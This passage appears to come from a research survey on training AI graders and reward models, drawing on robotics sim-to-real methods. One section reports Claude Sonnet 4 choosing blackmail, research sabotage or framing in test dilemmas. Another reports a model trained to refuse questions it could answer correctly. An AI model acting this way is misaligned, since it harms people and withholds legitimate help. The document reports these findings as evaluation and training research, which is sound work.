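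Such a rewrite can also change something irrelevant. For example, a clearer answer may be longer as well. The researchers therefore took pairs of answers and attached them to an unrelated question, to which both answers were useless, and labeled each pair a tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, training on a tie minimizes:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The loss is lowest when the model gives the same score to two answers that are both irrelevant to the question. If it scores the longer one higher, the loss rises, so training discourages it from rewarding length. The researchers didn't have to list the properties that shouldn't affect the score, which is useful because nobody can think of them all.

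On RewardBench, a test in which reward models choose the better of two answers, the method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety questions and from 85.9% to 94.4% on reasoning questions. Every version with tie pairs did better than the version trained only on changes in quality, so both kinds of pair seem to help.

Another way to make ties is to paraphrase an answer, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the quality of the content. Paraphrasing may also fail to produce the kinds of variation that the reward model will have to handle later. Attaching answers to an unrelated question requires no rewriting.

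They then tested Crome on altered versions of the benchmark, with paraphrases, irrelevant text, stray punctuation and other changes that should not affect the verdict. It did better than a competing method on 21 of 23 types of change, although it had not trained on them. But its accuracy fell by about 20% relative to the original benchmark, compared with about 22% for the competing method. These experiments didn't test transfer from easy tasks to hard ones.

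A developer could make ties for the proof grader in the same way, by taking a valid and an invalid proof of one theorem and presenting both as proofs of an unrelated theorem. Neither proves the unrelated theorem, so both should get the same score.

### Training a critic on inserted bugs

The closest parallel to sim-to-real transfer is probably a critic that learns from errors people inserted deliberately and then looks for errors that occurred naturally. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained such a critic, CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that wrote comments on problems in code.

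Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The researchers also replaced the critic with a newer one twice while collecting data. Updating the critic is a little like automatic domain randomization, which makes a simulator more varied as the policy improves.

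The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on code with inserted bugs that had been held out of training, and on code with ChatGPT mistakes that contractors had caught earlier during ordinary work. On these natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons. On the inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time.

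The two preference rates compare CriticGPT with human reviewers whose tasks differed in difficulty, so the difference between the rates doesn't show that CriticGPT was 17 points worse on natural bugs. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, which made the human critiques on that set less comprehensive. The natural set was easier partly because it contained only bugs that a person had already caught.

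Comparing two critics on the same set avoids this problem. The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT about as much as CriticGPT, but on ordinary ChatGPT data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT was more comprehensive and made fewer false or trivial complaints, so what it learned from inserted bugs carried over.

The transfer was incomplete, however. CriticGPT's advantage over the production version of ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This supports inserting a wide variety of error types and suggests that developers should compare them with the types found in a sample of real errors.

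Inserted bugs could also have left a telltale sign, such as a slight change in coding style where a contractor edited the code. A critic might then learn to detect editing instead of bugs. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether code had been tampered with. Small models did poorly, which suggests that there was no obvious sign. Larger models did better, but that result is harder to interpret because a model can also recognize altered code by finding the bug.

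For the proof grader, a developer could make the same test more informative by having the contractors who insert errors also rewrite some sentences without changing their meaning. If a classifier can distinguish these harmlessly edited proofs from untouched ones, the editing process has left a sign that a grader could exploit.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on unmodified code. These did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though only GPT-4, not human reviewers, judged this comparison. The researchers suspect the main problem was the quality of the rankings. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug, since they could check whether each critique mentioned it. Inserting errors may therefore help a grader mainly by making its training labels more reliable.

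The critic's training on code seemed useful for other tasks too. The researchers ran it on answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, reviewers who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second annotators who saw no critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably picked out worse answers, although its critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers.

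Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult programming problems. The contractors saw two programs for a competition problem, one of which passed all the tests, and had to choose the correct one without running them. The researchers had generated many programs per problem to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but used only one critique per program. Spending more computation on the critiques might have helped, but the result is discouraging because this experiment resembles grading hard tasks more than any other in the study.

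### Why inserted errors may not be enough

Matching the types of error that models make doesn't guarantee transfer. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from self-driving cars. A driving policy trained only on good driving gradually drifted toward the edge of its lane. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the policy to steer back.

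Wu and colleagues tried the same approach with three small language models, which learned to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors. Each error was followed by a statement that the model had made a mistake, and then by the correct step. The models were trained to write the statement and the correction, but not the error.

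For multiplication, the researchers chose which types of error to insert by studying the mistakes that similar models made. To measure how well the training data covered real errors, they then collected 100 from each model and generated 10,000 inserted errors for each of the same steps. Between 95% and 99% of the real errors appeared among the inserted ones, digit for digit.

To test the models, the researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and checked whether the model noticed the mistake in the next step. The natural errors came from a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions:

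| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models often repeated mistakes even when they detected them. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of natural ones.

The researchers think the models failed because real errors depend on their context. The researchers had inserted errors at random places, whereas a model makes its own errors in contexts that confuse it. An inserted error may have the same wrong digits as one of the model's own, but it appears in a step the model would have calculated correctly. This is a problem for the coverage condition from robotics, because a training set can include every error that will occur and still miss the combinations of error and context that make real errors hard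 to notice.

A grader might have less trouble because it judges another model's work instead of its own. CriticGPT found natural bugs in ChatGPT's code, even though OpenAI had trained both from the same pretrained model. But CriticGPT was much larger than the models Wu and colleagues tested, and people had chosen its training bugs partly because an existing critic missed them. A small grader trained on randomly placed errors seems more likely to fail.

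One remedy is to include natural errors from checkable tasks. *Critique to Verify* (2025) collects them at low cost by training a model to solve problems with known solutions and saving its attempts throughout training, which captures mistakes from several levels of skill. A small language model then writes critiques of these attempts. The developer of a proof grader could similarly collect failed proofs from several models and ask experts to mark where each goes wrong.

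Natural errors are realistic, but people can label only the ones they find, which tend to be the easier ones. Inserted errors can be labeled correctly even when they are too subtle for most reviewers to find. A developer therefore has reason to use both, and to test the grader on natural errors that weren't used to design the inserted ones.

Asking a language model to insert realistic errors could save effort. Wu and colleagues found this difficult in early experiments because the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or produced implausible mistakes. The experiments used small models on simple tasks, and current models may do better.

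### How many kinds of error to include

The proof grader's table lists five types of error, but a real training set might need dozens, depending on how much a grader learns about one type from examples of another.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for probes that monitored conversations. Each probe checked whether the situation was high-stakes, whether a reply was harmful, or whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the tests used 14 other sets of conversations, each representing one kind of situation or failure.

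The probes needed very different amounts of data. Checkervarty measured this with the *half-gain size*, the number of training examples that gives half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

This was because training the probe on one kind of instruction failure did little to help it recognize the others. Learning to recognize an unjustified refusal, for example, may not help a probe recognize a reply that contradicts a document. Each kind of instruction failure was not much harder to learn on its own. When the training and test examples were of the same kind, the half-gain size was about 7 to 11 for all three subjects.

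A developer can estimate this in advance. They write examples of K kinds, train a probe on one kind and test it on the others. The score, A, is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A mixed training set then needs about R times as many examples as a single kind would:

R = 1 + 2 × (K − 1) × (1 − A)

R is 1 if the probe transfers perfectly, and rises to K, the number of kinds, if it does no better than chance, because every kind then needs its own examples. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a transfer score of 0.80, the formula gives an R of 3, while the measured value was about 5. The formula is accurate enough for a rough budget, since it came within a factor of two of the measured value in 8 of 13 cases with generated examples and in 12 of 14 with examples from the same sources as the test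 sets.

The developer of the proof grader could use the same method to decide which kinds of flaw need more examples. A few examples of each may be enough if a grader trained on missing cases also recognizes circular arguments. Otherwise, each kind needs its own set. Checkervarty tested only three subjects and simple probes, so a full-scale grader may need very different amounts of data. The formula compares only the kinds of flaw on the developer's list, so it can't show whether the list is complete.

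The experiment also found a gap between generated and real examples. Probes trained on real examples of the right kind scored between 0.99 and 1.00, while those trained on generated examples of the same kind scored between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more generated examples did not close the gap. But when a language model first read some of the real examples and wrote the instructions for generating new ones, the score rose by up to 0.23. Looking at a few real cases can therefore be more useful than generating hundreds more from a general description. However, many of the test conversations counted here as real were partly artificial. For instance, some of the failures to follow instructions were made by replacing the original reply with a standard refusal.

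### Training on cases that resemble the test

When a grader fails a test, adding similar examples to its training data may raise its score without making it a better grader overall. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that most attempts to improve reward models with additional data help only with the kinds of change the developers had in mind.

Anthropic had a similar experience when it trained a language model to behave well, though the model was not a grader, so any lesson for graders is an inference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in very similar dilemmas lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

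Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The researchers got the same improvement on the test from a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. They needed only 3 million tokens (word fragments) of it, compared with 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on the advice also did best in an audit. These results depended on the quality of the advice. The misbehavior rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

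Irrelevant variation also helped. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues started with training conversations that contained harmful requests. They left the requests unchanged but added descriptions of software tools the model had no reason to use and made the background instructions more varied. Misbehavior on the dilemmas then fell slightly but significantly faster during training. The tools were somewhat like the distractors on a robot's table, but the new instructions may account for some of the improvement.

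If graders behave similarly, then when the proof grader misses a circular argument, it would be better for its developer to add examples that explain why a step does or doesn't follow, across several types of error, than to add only more circular arguments. The developer should also keep at least one type of error out of training, because improvement on that type would be better evidence that the grader had learned to check reasoning.

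## Problems that more variation does not fix

A grader may keep missing the same kind of error however varied its training data becomes. Its input may lack the fact that decides whether the answer is right, or the grader may be badly designed for the task, for example because it has to give a verdict without first working through the problem. One robotics study found that randomization could not make up for similar problems.

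### A robot that walked without randomization

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, to trot and to pace (swing both legs on one side together). They did not vary the simulator's physics, yet the policies worked on the real robot. Other researchers had needed randomization and further adaptation on the robot to get similar gaits from a Laikago.

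The policies could handle larger errors than the simulator probably contained. The real robot could trot with an extra 10 kg on its back, while the manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5% of the true value. It could also trot with a control delay of 16 ms, while the real delay was usually under 4 ms.

The earlier researchers had made two different design choices, and Xie and colleagues tried each of them. They removed the body's velocity from the pacing policy's input. For the trotting policy, they made the motors four times as stiff, so that each joint moved more forcefully toward its target angle. They trained both versions with and without randomized mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay. The pushes and delays in this table are the largest that the policies withstood in simulation, averaged over three policies:

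| Policy | Sideways push | Control delay | Worked on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 43 N | 17 ms | Yes |
| Pace, no velocity | 22 N | 12 ms | No |
| Pace, no velocity, randomized | 13 N | 38 ms | No |
| Trot, original design | 50 N | 17 ms | Yes |
| Trot, stiff motors | 18 N | 17 ms | No |
| Trot, stiff motors, randomized | 12 N | 41 ms | No |

Randomization made the policies much better at handling delay, which the real robot hardly had, but did not fix either design. Without velocity readings, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over. Adding sideways pushes to training didn't help, because the policy still had no direct measurement of how fast the robot was drifting.

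The stiff motors also caused the robot to kick backward sometimes, because the policy expected a foot to be on the ground when it was still in the air. Stiff motors move the leg where the policy sends it, so a foot landing slightly early or late matters more than it does with soft motors. With soft motors, a joint rarely reaches its target angle, and the policy is in effect choosing how hard to push.

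Unnecessary randomization also made the robot slower. When Xie and colleagues added it to the trotting policy that already worked, the top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the real robot. But randomization helped when they aimed it at a specific problem. They added an artificial delay to the controls, and the original policy failed once the delay exceeded 17 ms. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 ms, and no other randomization, could handle 32 ms on the real robot.

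Researchers who trained a legged robot in simulation recommend finding the cause of a failure before randomizing anything, and then randomizing only the parameters responsible. They tested only one policy per gait for robustness on the real robot, and they expect a larger gap between simulation and reality for faster movements such as running. Some tasks do need randomization, since a robot hand trained without randomized physics could barely turn a block.

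### What a grader cannot see

A grader can lack information just as the pacing robot did. Suppose an answer cites a medical trial as evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure. If the grader sees only the answer, it can't check what the trial found. Thousands of varied examples may teach it to notice invented journal names, but not what this trial found. If two cases have identical inputs but different correct verdicts, any grader that gives one verdict per input will get at least one of them wrong, regardless of its training.

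A program's behavior is slightly different because it follows from the code, which the grader can see, but working it out may take thousands of steps. A grader that must score immediately has the information it needs but no good way to use it, so the problem is the grader's design. An omitted step in a proof can be either kind of problem, because a strong grader may be able to fill it in, while a weaker one can only guess whether someone could.

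Developers can respond in several ways:

| Remedy | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the steps | An argument to check line by line | The steps may be persuasive but wrong |
| Run the code | The program's actual output | The program may fail on inputs nobody tried |
| Search | The text of the cited source | The source may be mistaken or impossible to find |
| Require a formal proof | A mechanical check of every step | The formal statement may not match the intended claim |

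Asking the model to show its steps is the easiest remedy, but those steps come from the same model whose answer is in doubt. Running code and searching add evidence that the model didn't write. A formal proof is the most reliable remedy where one is possible, because a simple program checks the logic and the grader only has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. But much of what people want graders to judge, such as whether an experiment supports a conclusion, has no agreed formal version.

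In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a grader that can use such tools. It is based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The grader plans a list of checks, carries them out one at a time, and can run a short Python program up to three times before giving its verdict. It goes through each solution twice, once forward from the premises and once backward from the conclusion.

The researchers used it to choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem. This table shows how often the chosen solution was correct on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on questions from the 2023 Chinese college entrance exam:

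| Grader | MATH500 | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| New grader without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| New grader with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

More than half of the improvement on each test came without Python. The original model could already reason before giving a verdict, so the improvement seems to have come more from a more systematic way of checking, and the training to carry it out, than from the tool. This makes sense for mathematics problems, where the tool only does calculations the grader could in principle do itself.

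Tools may be more useful when the grader lacks a fact. Zhang and colleagues also let their grader search the web while judging answers to 150 questions that required combining several facts. It judged about 66% of the answers correctly, compared with about 40% for the original model. A model six times larger, using only the text, judged about 63% correctly, perhaps because it had learned more of the facts. The experiment didn't test the new grader without search, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from searching.

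Because of the extra checking, the grader on average wrote more than three times as much text as the original model and took nearly three times as long. About one in ten of its Python calls ended in an error.

### Teachers that see hidden facts

A robot can't always get a better sensor. No camera can reliably measure how slippery the ground is, for example. But the simulator contains the exact friction, and *teacher-student training* can use such facts even though the real robot won't have them. One policy learns with these facts and is then used to train a second policy that works without them.

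Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used this method for ANYmal, a four-legged robot:

1. Train the teacher by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its input includes the robot's normal sensor readings, the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and the forces on the feet.
2. Let the student walk in the simulator. Its input is only the last two seconds of readings from sensors that the real robot has, such as joint angles and body tilt.
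3. At each moment, calculate what the teacher would do in the same situation, and train the student to do the same. Also train it to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the hidden facts.
4. Run the student on the real robot without the teacher.

In step 3 the student does the walking, so it gets into trouble in its own ways and learns how the teacher would recover.

The student controlled two robots in four one-hour missions at an underground exploration competition and never failed. It also walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation, although the simulator had only rigid ground. A similar network trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher didn't learn to balance and walk in the time allowed.

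The method works because the hidden facts affect the sensor readings. For example, when a foot hits a step, the leg stops sooner than expected. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to recover these facts from the student's internal activations, and it could estimate the height of the ground and which feet were touching it.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this kind of inference adds to randomization. Its policy for a smaller robot, the A1, learned with access to hidden facts such as friction and the weight of the robot's load. A second network then learned to estimate a summary of these facts from the last half second of movement. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimates and 76.2% with the true facts, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained only to withstand the variation. All three had trained on the same range of conditions,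 so the estimates provided about 80% of the improvement that the true facts did. On the real robot, the policy with estimates crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of its runs.

The estimates didn't need to identify each physical property. A version trained to predict the exact values succeeded in only 56.5% of simulated trials, because different combinations of properties can have the same effect on the robot. Errors in the estimates can still cause problems, so *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) added a final stage in which the policy trains with the estimates instead of the true information.

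The student can't infer a fact that doesn't affect its input. ANYmal's student had no camera, and Lee and colleagues point out that it would walk off a cliff if told to. The teacher knew the shape of the ground, but the student couldn't detect a drop from its joint readings until a foot was already over the edge.

### Learning to grade from a reference answer

For a grader, the hidden fact could be a correct solution. The teacher judges an answer with this solution as input, and the student learns to reach the same judgment without it.

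Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, tested this with one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in both roles. As the teacher, it received a mathematics problem, a solution to judge and a correct reference solution. It studied the reference, critiqued the other solution step by step, and wrote a corrected version. The researchers kept a critique only if the model accepted the corrected version without seeing the reference. They then trained the model on 170,000 of these critiques, leaving the references out of its input.

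This table shows its F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench. Here the grader also had to correct the solution, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ProcessBench scores.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| After training | 80.2 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 27.8 |

The reference seems to account for most of the improvement. Averaged over these four sets and another benchmark, the model's score rose from 37.8 to 45.1. It reached only 38.7 when the teacher critiqued the same solutions to the same problems without a reference. That teacher tended to approve flawed solutions, and the student trained on those mistaken critiques.

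The method had more trouble with hard problems. About 92% of the critiques of grade-school problems passed the researchers' filter, compared with 27% for olympiad problems. Easy problems may still be good training material. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 critiques per model, training on simpler problems gave an F1 of 42.3, compared with 38.1 for more complex ones. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the teacher writes better critiques of simple problems. They measured complexity by how many different answers a set of models gave, so the simpler problems were not necessarily ones that people could check. The main training set included olympiad problems, so the experiment as a whole doesn't test easy-to-hard generalization.

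The student could improve because a correct solution to a mathematics problem can, in principle, be worked out from the problem itself. In the medical example, if 70% of the cited trials in the training data support the claims they are cited for, and nothing in the text shows which ones do, the student can best imitate the teacher by giving every citation a score of about 0.7. The student then can't tell good citations from bad ones, even if the teacher is right every time.

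*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from imitating a teacher that always succeeds. In its example, the task is to write a string of all 0s or all 1s, and the student chooses each digit at random. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's string and writes it in every position, so it always succeeds. But the student doesn't have the last digit while writing the earlier ones. At each position, the teacher's choice is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the student imitates it best by continuing to choose at random.

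An experiment with factual questions had a similar result. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer short questions or say "I don't know". The reward came from a judge that, in some runs, could see the correct answer. On new questions, models trained with the judge that saw the answers got only about one more question per hundred right than models rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer. Learning the capital of one country doesn't teach a model the capital of another. These models answered questions rather than graded them, but a grader that had to know the same facts would presumably have the same difficulty.

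General habits, including bad ones, carried over much more easily than facts. A judge without the correct answers had to be made stricter before the models learned to say "I don't know". At its strictest setting, it rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One model trained by this judge then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. Models trained by the judge that saw the correct answers refused none of them. Giving a judge the correct answers can therefore keep it from passing on a mistaken rule, even when the facts in those answers don't transfer.

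Training with information hidden from the student can also do harm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews experiments in which a language model that has seen the solution teaches a copy of itself that hasn't. The paper uses a rule from robotics that hidden information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its own input, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorize it. In one experiment, such training lowered accuracy by up to a relative 17% in models that reason at length. The teacher already knew the answer, so it had no need to hesitate or try another approach, and the student learned to do less of both.

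A grader could pick up a similar habit. A teacher that sees the reference answer can reject a solution because its answer doesn't match, without finding the mistake. Tang and colleagues found critiques that approved every step and then suddenly declared the last one wrong. Their filter was meant to remove these critiques, and leaving it out lowered F1 from 40.2 to 37.2 in the smaller experiment.

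Showing the teacher less may help. Robert and Qader cite a comparison in which a student scored 59.5 on a Chinese exam benchmark when its teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when the teacher saw nothing extra, and 71.3 when the teacher saw hints about the steps without the calculations. The student was learning to answer questions, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison with graders.

### Finding the cause of a failure

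These experiments suggest a way to find out why a grader fails, though no one seems to have tested the full sequence of steps. The method uses checkable tasks, because the developer has to know which verdicts are wrong.

1. Collect the grader's wrong verdicts and sort them by type of error. Start with the most common type.
2. Give experts exactly what the grader saw, and don't let them look anything up. If they can reach the right verdict, go to step 5. If they can't, the input probably lacks something.
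3. Add the suspected missing fact, such as the passage from the cited source, and run the grader again without retraining it. Also try an irrelevant passage of the same length. If only the relevant passage helps, the grader lacked information.
4. If a tool could find this fact on hard tasks too, give the grader the tool. Otherwise, train a small model to predict the fact from the grader's input, much as Lee and colleagues recovered the shape of the ground. If it does better than guessing on new subjects, a teacher with a reference may help. If it doesn't, have the grader report that it can't judge these cases.
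5. If the experts could judge the answers, test the grader on new examples that closely resemble its training data. If it fails on those too, change the design before adding variety. Let it reason before scoring, make it check one step at a time, or use a stronger model.
6. If it fails only when a particular property changes, such as the length of the proof, vary that property in training and leave the others alone. Then test the grader on its original tasks again, in case the added variation has made it worse at them, as it made the trotting robot slower.

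## How wide to vary, and how to spend a few expert labels

After choosing which property to vary, a developer has to decide how widely to vary it. Wider is not always better, since unnecessary variation made Xie and colleagues' trotting robot slower. Engineers can also use some time on the real robot to find the right values, and then vary them less.

An expert's label on a hard task is the closest thing a grader has to a real trial. These labels are expensive and sometimes wrong, and a developer may have only a few dozen or a few hundred.

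### Measuring a pendulum or varying it

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared the two options on a simulated, motor-controlled pendulum. One simulator stood in for the real world. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, and the training algorithm had no access to either value. The policy was trained in a second simulator, where the engineer's initial guess for both was 1.0.

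The researchers varied the amount of measurement and the width of the training range. To measure the "real" pendulum, they drove it with random motor commands for 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 runs, then looked for the mass and length that best predicted its noisy speed readings. In training, they varied both parameters around that estimate by one of five amounts, from zero to 50% in either direction. They trained ten policies for each of the 25 combinations. They also tried a very wide range, from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters, without any measurement.

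The scores are negative costs, so a score closer to zero is better:

| Measurement runs | Variation in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −771 |
| 0 | Anywhere from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | None | about −420 |
| 10 | None | −344 |
| 50 | None | −337 |

Training on the wide range did no better than training on the wrong guess, even though the range contained the true values. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. Once they had some measurements, varying the parameters by 20% either way lowered performance by 18 to 35 points, and varying them by 50% lowered it by 165 to 198.

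The measurements didn't have to be very accurate. After 50 runs, the average error in the estimates was still more than half that of the original guess, partly because sensor noise biased them. Without any measurements, variation helped when the original guess was far off and hurt when it was nearly right.

This was an easy case for measurement because only two numbers were unknown and both simulators used the same equations, so the training simulator could match the "real" pendulum exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect variation to be more useful when no choice of parameters can reproduce the real system. The policies trained with the widest ranges may also have needed more training. They got the same 75,000 steps as the others, and variation had made training much slower for Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot hand.

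### When the simulator is wrong in structure

A real robot arm gave a different result. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, trained policies to reach a point, push a puck across a table, and slide a puck to a target by tilting a plate. They first fitted the simulated arm's movements to recordings of the real one. Then they compared training without variation, randomizing the simulator's parameters, and *random force injection*, which keeps the parameters fixed but applies random forces to the robot and objects at every step. These are the successes on the real robot for policies without memory:

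| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Randomized parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 |

Fitting the simulator was not enough here, although it had been for the pendulum. The random forces, which didn't represent any particular missing effect, pushed the simulated robot into a wider variety of situations. That may be why they helped with errors nobody had identified.

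Random forces were also easier to set up. They had 7 to 13 settings and took a few hours, while choosing ranges for the 31 to 67 randomized parameters took several days. Using random forces and also adding noise and delays to the sensor readings reduced the successes to 15, 8 and 0. Valassakis and colleagues suspect that this version needed more tuning. They limited the tuning of every method and found no clear overall winner, so their result doesn't show that random forces would beat carefully tuned randomization.

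*AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2023) took another approach to simulators that can't match reality. It chose the simulator's parameters by how well the resulting policy did the task, instead of how closely the simulator reproduced the real movements. In one task, a robot had to scoop up food with a spatula. A method that tried to match the real movements correctly modeled a slice of cucumber as a thin cylinder, but the policy trained on that model failed completely. AdaptSim incorrectly modeled the slice as an ellipsoid, and its policy succeeded 60% of the time.

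The same pattern appeared in tests on four versions of a simulated double pendulum, all with parameters outside the training simulator's range. In all four, the matching method reproduced the pendulum's motion more closely than AdaptSim did, but its policies scored lower. In one case they scored 0.23, compared with 0.95 for AdaptSim, where 1 is the best score possible within the training range.

AdaptSim needs few real trials because it learns in simulation which parameter changes improve a policy that has failed. It does this by treating many randomly chosen simulators as if each were the real world. On a task of pushing a heavy bottle, it did about as well with 16 real trials as two methods trained directly on real data did with 40.

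Ren and colleagues also trained policies on the full range of parameters without adjustment. These policies scored lower than those from the matching method in all eight simulated bottle and food tests outside that range, so wide variation is not necessarily the best response to an inaccurate simulator. Measurement still helped, but measuring success at the task worked better than measuring similarity to the real system. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, also chose ranges by performance in the target setting. This raised the scores of two simulated walking robots by 102% and 80% on average compared with default ranges, although a second simulator stood in for the real world.

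### Adjusting the ranges from real trials

Engineers can combine measurement with variation by starting with a narrow range and moving it toward reality. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, did this with a method called SimOpt:

1. Give the simulator's parameters a bell-shaped distribution, narrow enough for a policy to learn the task.
2. Train a policy in simulation on parameters drawn from this distribution.
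3. Run the policy three times on the real robot, and record the robot's joint angles and the object's position.
4. Run the same policy in simulation with thousands of different parameter values. Measure how far each simulated recording is from the real ones.
5. Shift the distribution toward the values that gave the closest match. Limit the size of the shift, so that the policy doesn't end up in simulators very different from those it trained in.
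6. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the policy works on the real robot.

In one task, a robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. It missed at first, but after two rounds of adjustment, which used six real runs in total, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Another robot opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round.

Starting with a very wide range did not work as well. For the peg task, the wide range included pegs too big for the hole and ropes too short to reach it. In a simulated version of the drawer task, the policy learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, but at 10 cm it learned only to reach the handle. SimOpt started from a narrow range and could still adapt to a cabinet 22 cm away after five rounds.

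SimOpt only compares recordings, so it doesn't require labels for whether the real trials succeeded. Similarly, the developer of a grader could collect models' answers to hard tasks, compare their lengths, subjects and formats with those in the training data, and adjust the training data to match, all without expert labels. This would be an easy first step, but it wouldn't show which mistakes the answers contain or whether the grader catches them. AdaptSim's results also suggest that the training data most similar to the hard tasks may not produce the most accurate grader.

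### Training on simulated and real data together

Real data can also go straight into the training set. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, using 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each task and thousands of simulated ones. Policies trained only on the real demonstrations succeeded in 45.3% of trials on average. Adding existing simulated data that wasn't designed for these tasks raised this to 76.8%, adding simulations built to resemble the tasks raised it to 81.1%, and adding both raised it to 83.2%.

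The best mixture contained little real data. For one task, the researchers had 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, and the policy did best when 99% of the examples it saw in training were simulated. When they raised the share even closer to 100%, the policy's success rate fell from 95% to 60%.

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* examined how the value of simulated data depends on the amount of real data. With 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised successes from 2 to 14 out of 20. With 50, it raised them from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded every time without any simulated data. Performance eventually leveled off as more simulated data was added, but it leveled off at a higher point when there was more real data.

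The researchers also fitted a formula to tests in which a second simulator stood in for reality:

error ∝ S^(−0.332) × T^(−0.397)

Here S is the number of simulated demonstrations and T is the number from the target setting. Doubling S reduces the error by about 21%, and doubling T reduces it by about 24%, but doubling T requires far fewer demonstrations when T is small. With 2,000 simulated and 50 target demonstrations, the formula implies that one more target demonstration reduces the error as much as nearly 50 more simulated ones.

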